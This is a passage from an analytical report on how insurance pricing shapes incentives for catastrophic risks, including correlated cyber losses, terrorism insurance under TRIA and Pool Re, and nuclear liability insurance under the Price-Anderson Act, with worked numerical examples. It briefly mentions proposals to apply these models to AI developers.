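The connections between firms also change what an insurer has to charge. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, as with ordinary break-ins, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year. If all the clients depend on the same software, and there is a 1% chance a year that it fails and hits every one of them, the average is still 10 claims a year, but in any given year the insurer will receive either none or 1,000.

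The standard deviations are

$$\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1{,}000 \times \sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 100$$

A common standard is for an insurer to hold enough capital to pay the claims of a year so bad that a worse one comes only once in 250 years. In the first worked example in the opening section, each dollar of capital cost the insurer about 12 cents a year after interest. Applying both figures here gives:

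| | Independent losses | One shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 10 | 10 |
| Claims in the 1-in-250 year | 19 | 1,000 |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $9 million | $990 million |
| Annual cost of that capital per client | about $1,100 | about $119,000 |
| Premium per client before expenses | about $11,100 | about $129,000 |

Hardly any firm would pay $129,000 to remove an expected loss of $10,000. The insurer could cut the limit from $1 million to $100,000, which would reduce the capital it needs to $99 million. But each dollar of coverage would cost as much as before, and a client hit by the failure would bear 90% of its loss.

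Even partly correlated losses can cause trouble for an insurer. Böhme and colleagues simulate 200 clients, each with a 20% chance of losing $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $40 million. If losses are independent, a year with $100 million in losses would be more than ten standard deviations above the average, so the insurer could ignore it. With a correlation of 0.3, such a year becomes a real possibility.

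Actual cyber insurers fall between the extremes. *Projecting Cyber Insurance Growth*, from CyberCube, a company that sells catastrophe models, estimates that $20 billion of capital backed US standalone cyber policies in 2023, on $8 billion in premiums. That is $2.50 of capital for each dollar of premium, five times as much as in the opening section's example. If each dollar of capital costs 12 cents a year, capital costs would take up 30% of the premium, compared with about 6% in that example.

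Insurers usually reduce this cost by spreading their business across countries and industries, so that one hurricane can't hit all their clients. That works less well for cyber risk, because a bank in Canada and a factory in Germany may use the same cloud provider. Reinsurers have the same difficulty, and they stopped covering cyber risk in the early 2000s because they feared a "cyber hurricane". FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that federal reinsurance would lower insurers' cost of capital. The US already provides this kind of backstop for terrorism.

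### What the extra charge does to incentives

Suppose a client pays $10,000 for its independent risk and another $10,000 for its share of the cost of a software failure. Better passwords and staff training might halve the first amount, but they won't reduce the second because they can't stop a supplier from releasing faulty software. The client would save $5,000 with or without the second charge, but the charge reduces that saving from 50% of its premium to 25%.

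A client could lower the second charge by using different software or keeping a way to work without it. In the example with one shared event, a client that became immune would reduce the insurer's worst loss by $1 million and could save the whole $129,000 if pricing were accurate. Böhme and colleagues hope such discounts would encourage firms to use more varied technology. To offer these discounts, an insurer would have to know which suppliers each client relies on, and at least one underwriter said clients could buy coverage without disclosing that.

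The supplier is often the only company that can prevent the failure, and it doesn't pay its customers' premiums. Higher premiums might eventually drive customers to a safer supplier, but switching would be expensive for many, and some markets have few alternatives. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problem with AI, since many companies rely on a few developers' models.

Insurers' advice can make their clients' defenses more alike. Woods and Simpson (2018), in *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts security investments*, simulate an insurer that learns from attacks on some clients and warns the rest. The warnings help only if the clients have different defenses. If they all leave the same weakness open, attackers can exploit it at all of them before the insurer learns of it.

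### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

In June 2017 attackers hid malicious software, later named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It destroyed data and spread from companies' Ukrainian offices through their global networks, so it could hit victims in other countries who had no quarrel with anyone in Ukraine. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House assessed the damage at more than $10 billion.

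Some victims claimed on ordinary property policies that did not clearly cover or exclude cyberattacks. Insurers call this exposure "silent cyber." An insurer that hadn't considered the risk could hardly have set premiums that encouraged clients to reduce it. Zurich refused to pay the food company Mondelez, arguing that the attack was an act of war, and the two settled in 2022 after a long lawsuit.

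Woods and Moore cite a 2017 survey of 395 insurance professionals about events such as WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak a month before NotPetya. Only 15% said that such events had a moderate or significant effect on underwriting, and 45% said they had none. Since then, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, many insurers have excluded state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. These exclusions protect insurers from the largest correlated losses, but premiums then no longer reflect those losses or the harm that clients might pass on to others. Clients have to prepare for the excluded attacks without any discount.

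A similar problem occurred without any attacker on July 19, 2024, when CrowdStrike, a US security software company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike's product protects individual computers from intruders, a precaution that insurers encourage and sometimes require. Firms that had bought it were probably safer from ordinary attacks, but using it exposed them all to the same faulty update. A discount based only on each firm's own chance of a break-in would not have accounted for that shared risk.

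### Whether insurers have priced the market correctly

In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, Trout argues that insurers have priced cyber risk adequately overall, even if they distinguish poorly between clients. Loss ratios give this some support. Even in 2020, after ransomware surged, the average US cyber insurer paid out about 67 cents of each premium dollar in claims, and the market kept growing. Adequate overall pricing matters for Trout's earlier argument that even crude premiums can restrain a risky activity.

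Good results in ordinary years are much weaker evidence that an insurer has priced a catastrophe correctly. In the example with one shared event, an insurer has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. If it held no capital and charged each client only $11,100, it would look very profitable over those ten years. When the software failed, it would owe $1 billion and have at most $111 million in saved premiums to pay it.

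## Terrorism insurance after 2001: pricing a risk with almost no loss history

US insurers made a more extreme version of this mistake with terrorism. Until September 11, 2001, standard commercial policies usually covered it at no extra charge, so an office tower's owner saved nothing on insurance by guarding against a bomb. According to Trout, the attacks that day cost insurers $32.5 billion, more than any earlier event, out of about $80 billion in total damage.

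After the September 11 attacks, insurers and reinsurers excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism coverage. It then paid $6.9 million for $150 million, more than 275 times as much for each dollar of coverage. Ignoring expenses, an insurer would break even at the old price if an attack used up the whole limit once in 6,000 years, and at the new price if one did so once in 22 years. The danger to the airport surely hadn't changed that much. Insurers had lost a great deal of capital and had little evidence for either price.

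Insurers had some warning before September 11. A truck bomb damaged the World Trade Center in 1993, and IRA bombs in London had already led reinsurers to withdraw terrorism coverage in Britain. Trout describes September 11 as a risk that insurers entirely failed to foresee, and argues that they price catastrophes competently once they recognize them. But by Trout's own account, US insurers barely reacted to earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

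### How a catastrophe model works

With so few attacks to learn from, insurers turned to catastrophe models. Specialist firms had built these for hurricanes and earthquakes, and by the end of 2002 they were selling versions for terrorism. A model has four steps:

1. **Events.** Modelers list the attacks that could happen, such as a truck bomb outside a particular tower, and give each one an annual probability.
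2. **Damage.** They estimate how much of each nearby building the attack would destroy.
3. **Exposed property.** They add the location and value of every building the insurer covers.
4. **Financial loss.** They apply each policy's deductible, limit and exclusions to find out what the insurer would pay.

Suppose a truck bomb destroys 60% of an $800 million tower and 25% of a $600 million tower across the street. The damage comes to $480 million and $150 million. If each policy has a $15 million deductible, the insurer pays $600 million.

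Real models repeat this calculation for thousands of attacks. A much shorter list might look like this:

| Attack | Chance per year | Insurer's loss | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several truck bombs on one day | 0.2% | $2 billion | 0.2% |
| One truck bomb beside a tower | 0.5% | $600 million | 0.7% |
| Car bomb | 1% | $150 million | 1.7% |
| Small device | 4% | $10 million | 5.7% |

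The last column, which assumes no more than one attack a year, traces the exceedance curve. This curve gives the chance that a year's losses will reach any particular size. The average annual loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability:

$$0.002 \times 2{,}000 + 0.005 \times 600 + 0.01 \times 150 + 0.04 \times 10 = \$8.9 \text{ million}$$

This is the expected loss, and the insurer bases its premiums on it. To decide how much capital to hold, the insurer uses the probable maximum loss, which is the loss that has only a small stated chance of being exceeded in a year, often 1 in 100 or 1 in 250. Despite the name, larger losses are possible. In the example, the 1-in-100 loss is $150 million, because the chance of anything larger is 0.7%. The 1-in-250 loss is $600 million.

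### What modelers knew and what they guessed

Modelers could estimate the damage from a given bomb fairly well. Engineers had learned how blasts weaken with distance from military tests and from buildings that terrorists had bombed. By a standard rule, the peak pressure depends on the scaled distance

$$Z = \frac{R}{W^{1/3}}$$

where $R$ is the distance from the bomb and $W$ the weight of the explosive. A bomb eight times as heavy therefore produces the same pressure at twice the distance. An estimate for one building can still be badly wrong, for example if the frame unexpectedly collapses, but engineers have something to check it against.

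Modelers had no such check on how often attacks would happen, so they asked former intelligence and counterterrorism officials for estimates and combined the answers. Some also borrowed from game theory. Gordon Woo of Risk Management Solutions, a leading modeling firm, assumed that attackers weigh a target's value to them against its security, and move to a softer target when somebody protects the first. This is a sensible way to divide a given number of attacks among possible targets, but it doesn't estimate how many attacks to expect.

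Errors in frequency matter a great deal. If the experts in the example were wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the results would change as follows:

| | One-fifth as frequent | As estimated | Five times as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $1.8 million | $8.9 million | $44.5 million |
| 1-in-250 loss | $10 million | $600 million | $2 billion |

Insurers can correct such errors only very slowly from claims. The chance of going 24 years without a major attack is 62% if one happens every 50 years on average, and 95% if one happens every 500 years. The quiet period since 2002 is therefore weak evidence for either estimate. Trout reports that underwriters express great uncertainty about the models but consider them better than nothing.

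Not knowing the frequency also makes it hard to set a discount. Suppose steel bollards would keep a truck bomb far enough from the $800 million tower to reduce the insurer's loss by $200 million. Engineers can estimate that figure from the physics of the blast. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 200 a year, the bollards save the insurer an average of $1 million a year. If it is 1 in 5,000, they save $40,000. If the bollards cost the owner the equivalent of $100,000 a year, they are worth buying in the first case but not in the second.

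Insurers could avoid estimating how often attacks would happen by limiting how much they covered in one place. They calculated the loss a five-ton truck bomb would cause in each part of a city and stopped selling policies where the total was too high. This helps an insurer stay solvent but gives a building owner no reason to install bollards.

### How the US backstop works

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in November 2002 to bring coverage back. The act requires commercial property and casualty insurers to offer terrorism coverage, though clients don't have to buy it (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026). In return, the federal government pays part of the losses from any attack that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism, if the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million in a year.

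Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance the program covers. The Treasury then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the other $500 million, or $300 million in all. The Treasury would pay the remaining $400 million. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the Treasury nor any insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more, so some claims could go unpaid.

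The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance. After an attack, it recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies, a process called recoupment. The law sets a minimum amount that the industry should bear, roughly the sum of all insurers' deductibles. If insurers' own payments fall below that minimum, the Treasury must collect 140% of whatever it spent to make up the shortfall. It can choose whether to recover the rest of its spending. The surcharge doesn't depend on how well a policyholder has protected its building, and it applies even to policyholders that bought no terrorism coverage.

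This arrangement weakens insurers' incentive to reward protection against the largest attacks. If the insurer with $700 million in losses had insisted on precautions that prevented $200 million of them, it would have saved only $40 million. The Treasury would have saved the other $160 million, but it charges no premium, so it can't offer a discount for those precautions. The problem doesn't arise for smaller attacks, because an insurer pays the whole loss until it meets its deductible.

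Without the federal backstop, however, many clients might have no terrorism coverage to discount. When TRIA briefly lapsed in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. The senator was arguing for renewal, but insurers would have had little reason to prepare those exclusions if they had been willing to cover terrorism without the backstop.

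The current program expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it through 2034. Its bill would also raise the minimum loss that the Treasury can certify from $5 million to $10 million in 2029 (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). On September 28, the Senate unanimously approved a different seven-year extension, so the two chambers had to agree on a single version (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The Treasury has never certified an attack under the program, so nobody knows how well the program's payments and surcharges would work.

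### Pool Re and its discount for security

Britain charges for its backstop in advance. After the IRA bombings, insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures terrorism coverage for its member insurers. Under the current scheme, members must quote a price for terrorism coverage to any eligible commercial client that asks (Pool Re, 2024). They must also reinsure all their eligible terrorism business with Pool Re, because otherwise they could keep the risk on the safest buildings and pass on the rest.

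Pool Re's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) sets out who would pay for a very large attack. Member insurers would pay the first £0.45 billion. Pool Re's own funds, private reinsurance, a bond whose investors share the losses and money held at the Treasury would bring the total to £13.1 billion. Beyond that, the Treasury would lend Pool Re whatever it needed. Pool Re (2025) notes that it pays the government an annual premium for this guarantee and has never had to use it. Pool Re has paid out £634 million since 1993.

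Until 2025, Pool Re based its prices for property cover on four postcode zones. Pool Re conceded in its *Members Note* (2024) that this simple tariff didn't truly reflect the risk. A price that varies only by location may influence where a company rents its next office, but it gives the owner of an existing tower no reason to make the building safer.

Pool Re did, however, offer a separate discount for security. Willis Towers Watson's *Pool Re broadens its reach* (2018) describes an increase from 2.5% to 5% and the launch of an online tool for firms to assess their own security. By late 2022, firms that met the benchmark could get 10% off, according to Insurance Times. The discount lasted three years. Insurers set their own prices for clients, but Willis Towers Watson found that they tended to pass on Pool Re's price with a small addition, so the discount was likely to reach the firm that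 earned it.

The discount was still small. A firm paying £20,000 a year for terrorism coverage would save £2,000 a year, or £6,000 over the three years. That might pay for a manager's time to write an evacuation plan and fill in the assessment, but not for bollards or blast-resistant windows. Firms also assessed themselves, which encourages overconfident answers, as cyber insurers' questionnaires do.

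General price changes could easily outweigh the security discount. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that in October 2022 Pool Re cut its prices by about 20% outside central London and by more than 30% in many rural areas, and credited better modeling. A Manchester firm that had done nothing about security therefore got a bigger reduction than the maximum security discount.

Since April 2025, Pool Re has used its own terrorism model to set one price for each member's whole portfolio. This should match each insurer's total risk more closely, but it ties the price less closely to individual buildings. Pool Re's 2024 guide lists discounts for policies with low limits and none for security, so the 10% credit may have ended with the old tariff. In June 2026, Pool Re launched a tool that grades the security of a client's sites and produces evidence to show insurers. Wells (2026), in *Pool Re launches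 TERRA to help policyholders manage terrorism risk*, mentions no fixed discount. Each insurer decides whether to charge less for a well-protected site.

### Whether owners responded

There is very little evidence that terrorism premiums made buildings safer. No published study appears to have compared the security of firms that could earn Pool Re's discount with that of similar firms that couldn't. In a testimonial on Pool Re's website, the property company JLL says that a large landlord used the assessment to understand its security and obtained a discount, but the landlord may already have had the precautions that qualified it for the discount.

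Terrorism premiums in the US vary with risk, but mostly in ways that an owner can't do much about. Trout finds evidence that insurers distinguish at least between sectors. A bank may therefore pay more than a warehouse, and it can't change sectors to lower its premium.

Many owners of prominent buildings added guards and barriers after 2001, but they had reasons besides insurance to do so, including fear for the people inside and pressure from tenants.

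A 2025 British law will require larger venues to take reasonable steps to reduce their vulnerability to attack and smaller ones to have emergency procedures. If venues become safer once the law takes effect, researchers will find it even harder to detect any effect of premiums.

### Precautions that depend on other people's

Even an accurate discount could encourage protection that only shifts attacks to other buildings. Suppose two identical towers each have a 0.5% chance of attack, and the first hires guards who make it half as attractive to attackers. If attackers choose targets in proportion to their attractiveness and the total number of attacks stays the same, the first tower's risk falls to 0.33% and the second's rises to 0.67%. An insurer that covers only the first tower should offer a discount, but the guards haven't reduced the total risk.

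In 2005, the economists Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani suggested that governments might have reason to subsidize terrorism insurance, partly because cheap coverage makes owners less likely to install protection that diverts attacks to other buildings. This reverses the usual case for risk-rated premiums, which is that they encourage owners to invest in protection. The argument applies mainly to visible deterrents, because blast-resistant glass that attackers don't notice reduces the damage without sending them to the building next door.

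In *Interdependent Security* (2003), Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal study how one party's precautions lose value when others take none. One of their examples is the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. Investigators traced the bomb to a bag that started its journey in Malta on another airline, so Pan Am could have lost the plane even if it had screened every bag at its own check-in desks.

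In a simple version of their model, an airline should screen its own bags if

$$c < pL(1-q)^m$$

where $c$ is the cost of screening, $p$ the chance that a bomb in one of its own bags destroys a plane, and $L$ the loss. The number of other airlines that don't screen is $m$, and $q$ is the chance that each of them passes on a bomb that destroys the plane. The last term is there because a bomb can destroy a plane only once. Screening its own bags does an airline no good if a transferred bag would have destroyed the plane anyway.

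Suppose there are 20 airlines, a loss would be $1 billion, $p$ is 1% and $q$ is 5%. Screening is worth $10 million to an airline if the other 19 screen their bags, but only $3.8 million if none of them do. If screening costs $6 million, each airline will screen if all the others do, but not if none of them do. Once ten airlines screen, screening is worth its cost to each of the rest. Kunreuther and Heal call this tipping, and it means that an industry body or regulator may need to persuade only some of the airlines.

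Those probabilities are far higher than any airline faces. If each airline that didn't screen bags had only a 0.01% chance of passing on a bomb, all 19 together would reduce the value of screening by just 0.2%. The problem becomes serious again if attackers look for the weakest airline, because screening by one airline then mostly changes where the bomb enters the system, and that airline's own planes remain exposed through transferred bags.

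An insurer that priced this correctly would give the careful airline only a small discount, and the airline might then decide not to screen. An insurer that covered every airline could do better by offering all of them a discount on the condition that they all screened, much as a cyber insurer could with connected firms. After September 11, the US government instead took over security screening from the airlines and required that every checked bag at US airports be screened.

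## Nuclear liability insurance: premiums based on engineering inspections

Nuclear insurers have almost as few disasters to learn from as terrorism insurers, but they can inspect the source of the danger. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, sends engineers into US nuclear plants and adjusts each plant's premium based partly on what they find. This is the closest working example of basing premiums on safety practices when the insured catastrophe is rare. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes the nuclear system as a model for AI.

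### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when utilities were largely refusing to build reactors without affordable liability insurance. Each site must now have $500 million of liability insurance, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator. If an accident causes more than that in damages to the public, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus another 5% if the money runs short. The two layers together provide just over $16 billion, which is also the most the industry can owe. If damages exceed that cap, Congress must decide whether to provide more relief. The act now runs until the end of 2065.

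Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm. The insurers pay $500 million, and reactor owners pay the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. A company with one reactor pays about 1% of that $9.5 billion whether the accident happens at its own plant or at another company's. Owners therefore have good reason to worry about each other's safety, but the shared layer gives a company no more reason to prevent an accident at its own plant than at any other.

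The act also channels the cost of an accident to the operator. If a faulty valve causes a release, the operator's policy covers the valve's manufacturer too, so the manufacturer has less to lose from selling a bad valve. After a severe accident, insurers and operators waive most of their legal defenses, so victims have to prove that the release harmed them but not that anybody was careless. This brings the insurer's expected claims closer to the actual harm, though a cancer that appears decades later would still be hard to trace to the plant.

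### How ANI sets a plant's premium

ANI is the only pool that sells this liability insurance. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report that contractors wrote for the NRC with ANI's help, describes how its underwriters work. They consider a reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Because there have been so few claims, they rely mainly on judgment. Size and location usually matter most, because a large reactor near a city could do more damage than a small, remote one. The owner of an existing plant can do little to change either.

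Premiums also depend on a reactor's operating history, over which the operator has more control. Underwriters compare each reactor's radioactive releases, regulatory record and abnormal events with those of all the other reactors they insure, then apply a credit or a charge. According to *Engineering for Safety* by American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), its engineers inspect sites partly to gather information for these ratings, and they also recommend ways to make accidents less likely or less harmful. Trout, relying on John Gudgel's dissertation *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), reports that ANI turns inspection findings into an "engineering rating factor", which can add a surcharge to the base premium.

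Trout doesn't say how large the surcharge can be, and ANI doesn't appear to publish it. It is probably small compared with a plant's other costs, because the whole premium is small. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. If ANI could add 25%, the maximum under the standard business liability plan in the opening section, the surcharge on that premium would be about $275,000 a year.

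The owner might get much of the surcharge back. ANI sets aside about 75% of premiums to pay claims, and ten years later it refunds part of this reserve based on the whole industry's claims. In 2018 it refunded about 92% of the reserve from 2008. If ANI refunded surcharges on those terms, the owner would get back about $190,000 after ten years, worth about $116,000 today at 5% interest, so the surcharge's net cost would be a little under $160,000.

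A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns $40,000 an hour, so the surcharge would equal about four hours of sales. A month-long shutdown for a safety problem would cost the plant almost $29 million in sales. Even the NRC's annual fee, about $5.6 million per reactor in 2026 according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*, is five times the average premium. A surcharge might still draw managers' attention to a fault, but the inspection report could do that on its own.

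Trout also reports that the rating factor correlates with the NRC's reports and with a safety index from the industry's own inspection body, but does not say how strong either correlation is. This is some evidence that ANI's engineers can tell better plants from worse ones. But some of the agreement may come from shared information, because ANI counts a plant's regulatory record when it rates operating history and keeps in touch with both other inspectors to avoid duplicating their work. Agreement among inspectors also does not show that the factor predicts accidents, or that any operator made its plant safer to reduce a surcharge.

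### The accident rate implied by premiums

Trout's main evidence that nuclear insurers price risk accurately concerns the average premium. It comes from Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, who worked backward from premiums to the accident rate that would justify them. In simplified form, their calculation was

$$\text{accident rate} = \frac{\text{premium} \times \text{share left after expenses}}{\text{insurer's cost in a major accident}}$$

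In 1981 the average liability premium at a site with one reactor was $380,000. About 70% of that, or $266,000, was left after expenses. Chernick and colleagues assumed a major accident would cost ANI between $73 million and $93 million, since the policy limit was then $160 million. Dividing those costs by $266,000 gives one major accident in roughly 275 to 350 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). After adjusting for interest and refunds and making similar calculations for property insurance, they settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

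The best-known government estimate was far lower. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, or Rasmussen report, traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core and put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

The two figures differ partly because they describe different events. The insurers' figure covers accidents that lead to very large claims, whether or not the core melts. Chernick and colleagues point out that the Rasmussen report assumed major damage to a plant was much more likely than the accidents it studied.

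ANI also set its 1981 premiums after the most serious accident in the history of US nuclear power, the partial core meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. By early 1981, US reactors of the standard type had run for 517 reactor-years with that one accident. An underwriter could have got close to 1 in 400 just by dividing one by 517.

Premiums set before the Three Mile Island accident are a better test of foresight. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, noted that insurers charged $1,000 for the last million dollars of coverage and that $580 of that premium was left for claims. That implied a chance of about 1 in 1,700 of an accident large enough to reach the last million. Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, used the same method to estimate the chance of an accident with damages as large as Three Mile Island's.

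| Source of the estimate | Kind of accident | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen report, 1975 | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| Premiums in 1973, from Denenberg | Liability claims of $40 million to $95 million | 1 in 1,700 |
| Premiums before the accident, from Wood | Liability claims of about $25 million | 1 in 1,060 |
| Premiums in 1981, from Chernick and colleagues | Very large insured loss | 1 in 400 |
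| Experience to early 1981 | Three Mile Island | 1 in 517 |

Wood calculated that the Rasmussen report implied a 1 in 33,000 chance per reactor-year of an accident with damages like Three Mile Island's. At that rate, the chance of seeing one within 500 reactor-years was 1.5%, compared with about 38% at the insurers' figure of 1 in 1,060. The insurers had therefore judged the risk much better than the government's experts, though if anything they had charged too little. But a single accident can't establish the true rate, since one would also have been unsurprising at 1 in 400.

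### How much of the premium was a charge for uncertainty

All the estimates from premiums assume that the premium money left after expenses pays for expected claims. If half of that money was compensation for taking an uncertain risk, the implied rate in 1981 falls from 1 in 400 to 1 in 800.

Suppose ANI's members had to set aside $160 million in capital, enough to cover one full loss, and each dollar cost them 12 cents a year, as in the cyber example. The capital would cost $19.2 million a year, or about $274,000 for each of the roughly 70 reactors then operating. That is more than the $266,000 of the average premium left after expenses, so on these assumptions we could not infer from the premium how often insurers expected an accident.

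Chernick and colleagues considered this problem and treated the charge for uncertainty as zero. They calculated that if ANI had lost everything it had at stake in one accident, foreign reinsurers would have paid half. The rest would have been about 4% of a year's profits for a group of large US insurers. Companies that big could use the same capital to back their hurricane and car insurance, so the true cost was probably well below $274,000, though probably above zero. Wood quotes the pool's general manager as saying that no company would tie up its resources for less than $1,000 per million dollars of coverage. Denenberg's 1 in 1,700 was based on exactly that price, so it may reflect the insurers' minimum price more than their opinion of the risk.

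Trout says that a later NRC study, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor 1992), used accident data to show that the insurers' figure had been more accurate than Rasmussen's. The report doesn't test the insurers' figure or mention insurers. NRC staff took near-accidents from 1969 to 1990, estimated how likely each had been to end in core damage, and added up the results for each year. The total fell sharply after the 1970s. Taylor trusts the trend but warns that the absolute rates are very uncertain.

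Later experience doesn't support 1 in 400 as a lasting rate. US plants have since run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, whereas that rate implies about ten very serious accidents. Either the insurers' estimate was too high or the plants became much safer, and Taylor's trend suggests that improved safety explains at least part of the difference.

Even an accurate average wouldn't show that ANI could price one operator's precautions. In 1981, liability premiums ranged from $273,000 to $750,000, mainly because the plants differed in size and location.

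### Who made the plants safer

The NRC's own rules are one obvious cause of the improvement. After Three Mile Island, the agency required better backup cooling, clearer control rooms and new emergency procedures. Taylor reports that the changes made one backup water system, which plays a key part in stopping most accidents, between 5 and 100 times more reliable. As the NRC's top staff official, Taylor would be expected to give the agency some credit.

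The industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant. In the 1980s INPO tracked emergency shutdowns, studied their causes and recommended ways to avoid them. By 1990 the average reactor had about 1.6 automatic shutdowns a year, close to the industry's target of 1.5.

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to harsh but private reviews and to the involvement of every operator's top executives. INPO's power doesn't come from prices or fines. Trout describes a case from a 1996 book by Joseph Rees in which a utility had ignored INPO's warnings, so INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Most managers would fear losing their jobs more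 than a $275,000 surcharge.

Operators also had a large commercial reason to improve. US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. For the 1,000-megawatt reactor above, that increase is worth about $105 million a year. Maintenance that prevents breakdowns can also prevent accidents, so plants might have become safer even if premiums had not depended on safety.

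Insurance also helped INPO by making membership hard for operators to avoid. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the operators, covers damage to the plants themselves, and Trout notes that its members have to join INPO. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this on-site coverage, and only NEIL sells it.

NEIL has more reason than ANI to prevent most accidents. Three Mile Island cost the liability insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while 1981 estimates put the reactor clean-up at about $1 billion. NEIL employs its own engineers to help members prevent losses. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*, NEIL can charge members ten times their annual premium if needed, though it never has. Each member therefore has a direct financial interest in NEIL being strict with the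 others.

Taylor concluded that nobody could measure how much of the improvement came from the NRC, INPO or the utilities' own efforts. Measuring the effect of ANI's rating factor would be even harder, because ANI inspected the same plants in the same years and its surcharges were probably small. The nuclear record is much better evidence for peer inspection, backed by a regulator and a condition of coverage, than for premium differences.

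### Whether the liability cap is a subsidy

Critics have long objected that the act spares the industry part of the cost of its accidents. Wood argued that Congress had capped liability because it assumed private insurers were too pessimistic, and that Three Mile Island had undermined this assumption. Reitze and Rowe (1987) thought the act gave the public only an "illusion of coverage" and proposed that utilities create a larger compensation fund of their own. AIER's *Nuclear Power* (2026), a paper from a free-market institute, calls for markets to determine both insurance and safety, without government incentives.

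The size of any subsidy depends on the accident rate, which nobody knows well. If an accident caused $50 billion of harm, the two layers of coverage would leave about $34 billion unpaid. With a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident per reactor-year, the expected unpaid harm is $340,000 a year for each reactor. With a 1 in 10,000 chance, it is $3.4 million, three times the average liability premium.

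Trout replies that a company can't pay more than it owns, so compulsory insurance with a liability cap well above what the company could pay is better than unlimited liability that ends in bankruptcy. This is convincing for a company whose only large asset is one nuclear plant, because victims could never have collected $16 billion from it. It is less convincing for a utility with $40 billion in assets, which would have much more to lose without the cap. In both cases, victims or taxpayers still bear costs that aren't included in the price of electricity. Trout also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. That is a reason to accept the subsidy, but it doesn't show that the cap isn't one.

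ANI's $500 million limit affects the premium more than the cap does. A precaution that reduced an accident's harm from $10 billion to $1 billion would save the reactor owners a combined $9 billion. ANI would pay $500 million either way, so even a perfectly accurate premium would include no discount for the precaution.

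## Compulsory insurance for hazardous activities

Nuclear reactor owners have to buy liability insurance, and US law puts a similar duty on many other businesses that could cause more harm than they can pay for, including landfills, oil and gas producers, taxi firms and owners of underground fuel tanks. These laws, called financial responsibility mandates, require a firm to show in advance that it can pay for harm through insurance, a bond or its own assets.

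An insurance mandate applies even to judgment-proof firms, which would rather risk bankruptcy than pay a premium. It also lets insurers keep a firm out of business, because a firm that no insurer will cover can't legally operate.

As Shavell's model showed, the premium alone can also drive out a firm whose business isn't worth the harm it risks. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, adds that the cost of arranging cover can close some firms worth keeping, especially if insurers demand collateral from owners who have little to pledge.

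### Ways to comply

Governments usually accept several kinds of proof, and these differ in how much reason they leave the firm to take care.

| Way to comply | Who pays for the harm | What the firm pays in advance | The firm's reason to take care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | The insurer, up to the limit | A premium that may vary with precautions | A lower premium and any losses it still bears |
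| Surety bond | The firm, or the bond's issuer if the firm can't pay | A fee that depends on its finances and record | It still owes the money, and a good record may lower the fee |
| Self-insurance | The firm | Nothing | It bears the whole loss while it is solvent |
| Public fund | Mostly taxpayers | Usually a flat fee | Very little |

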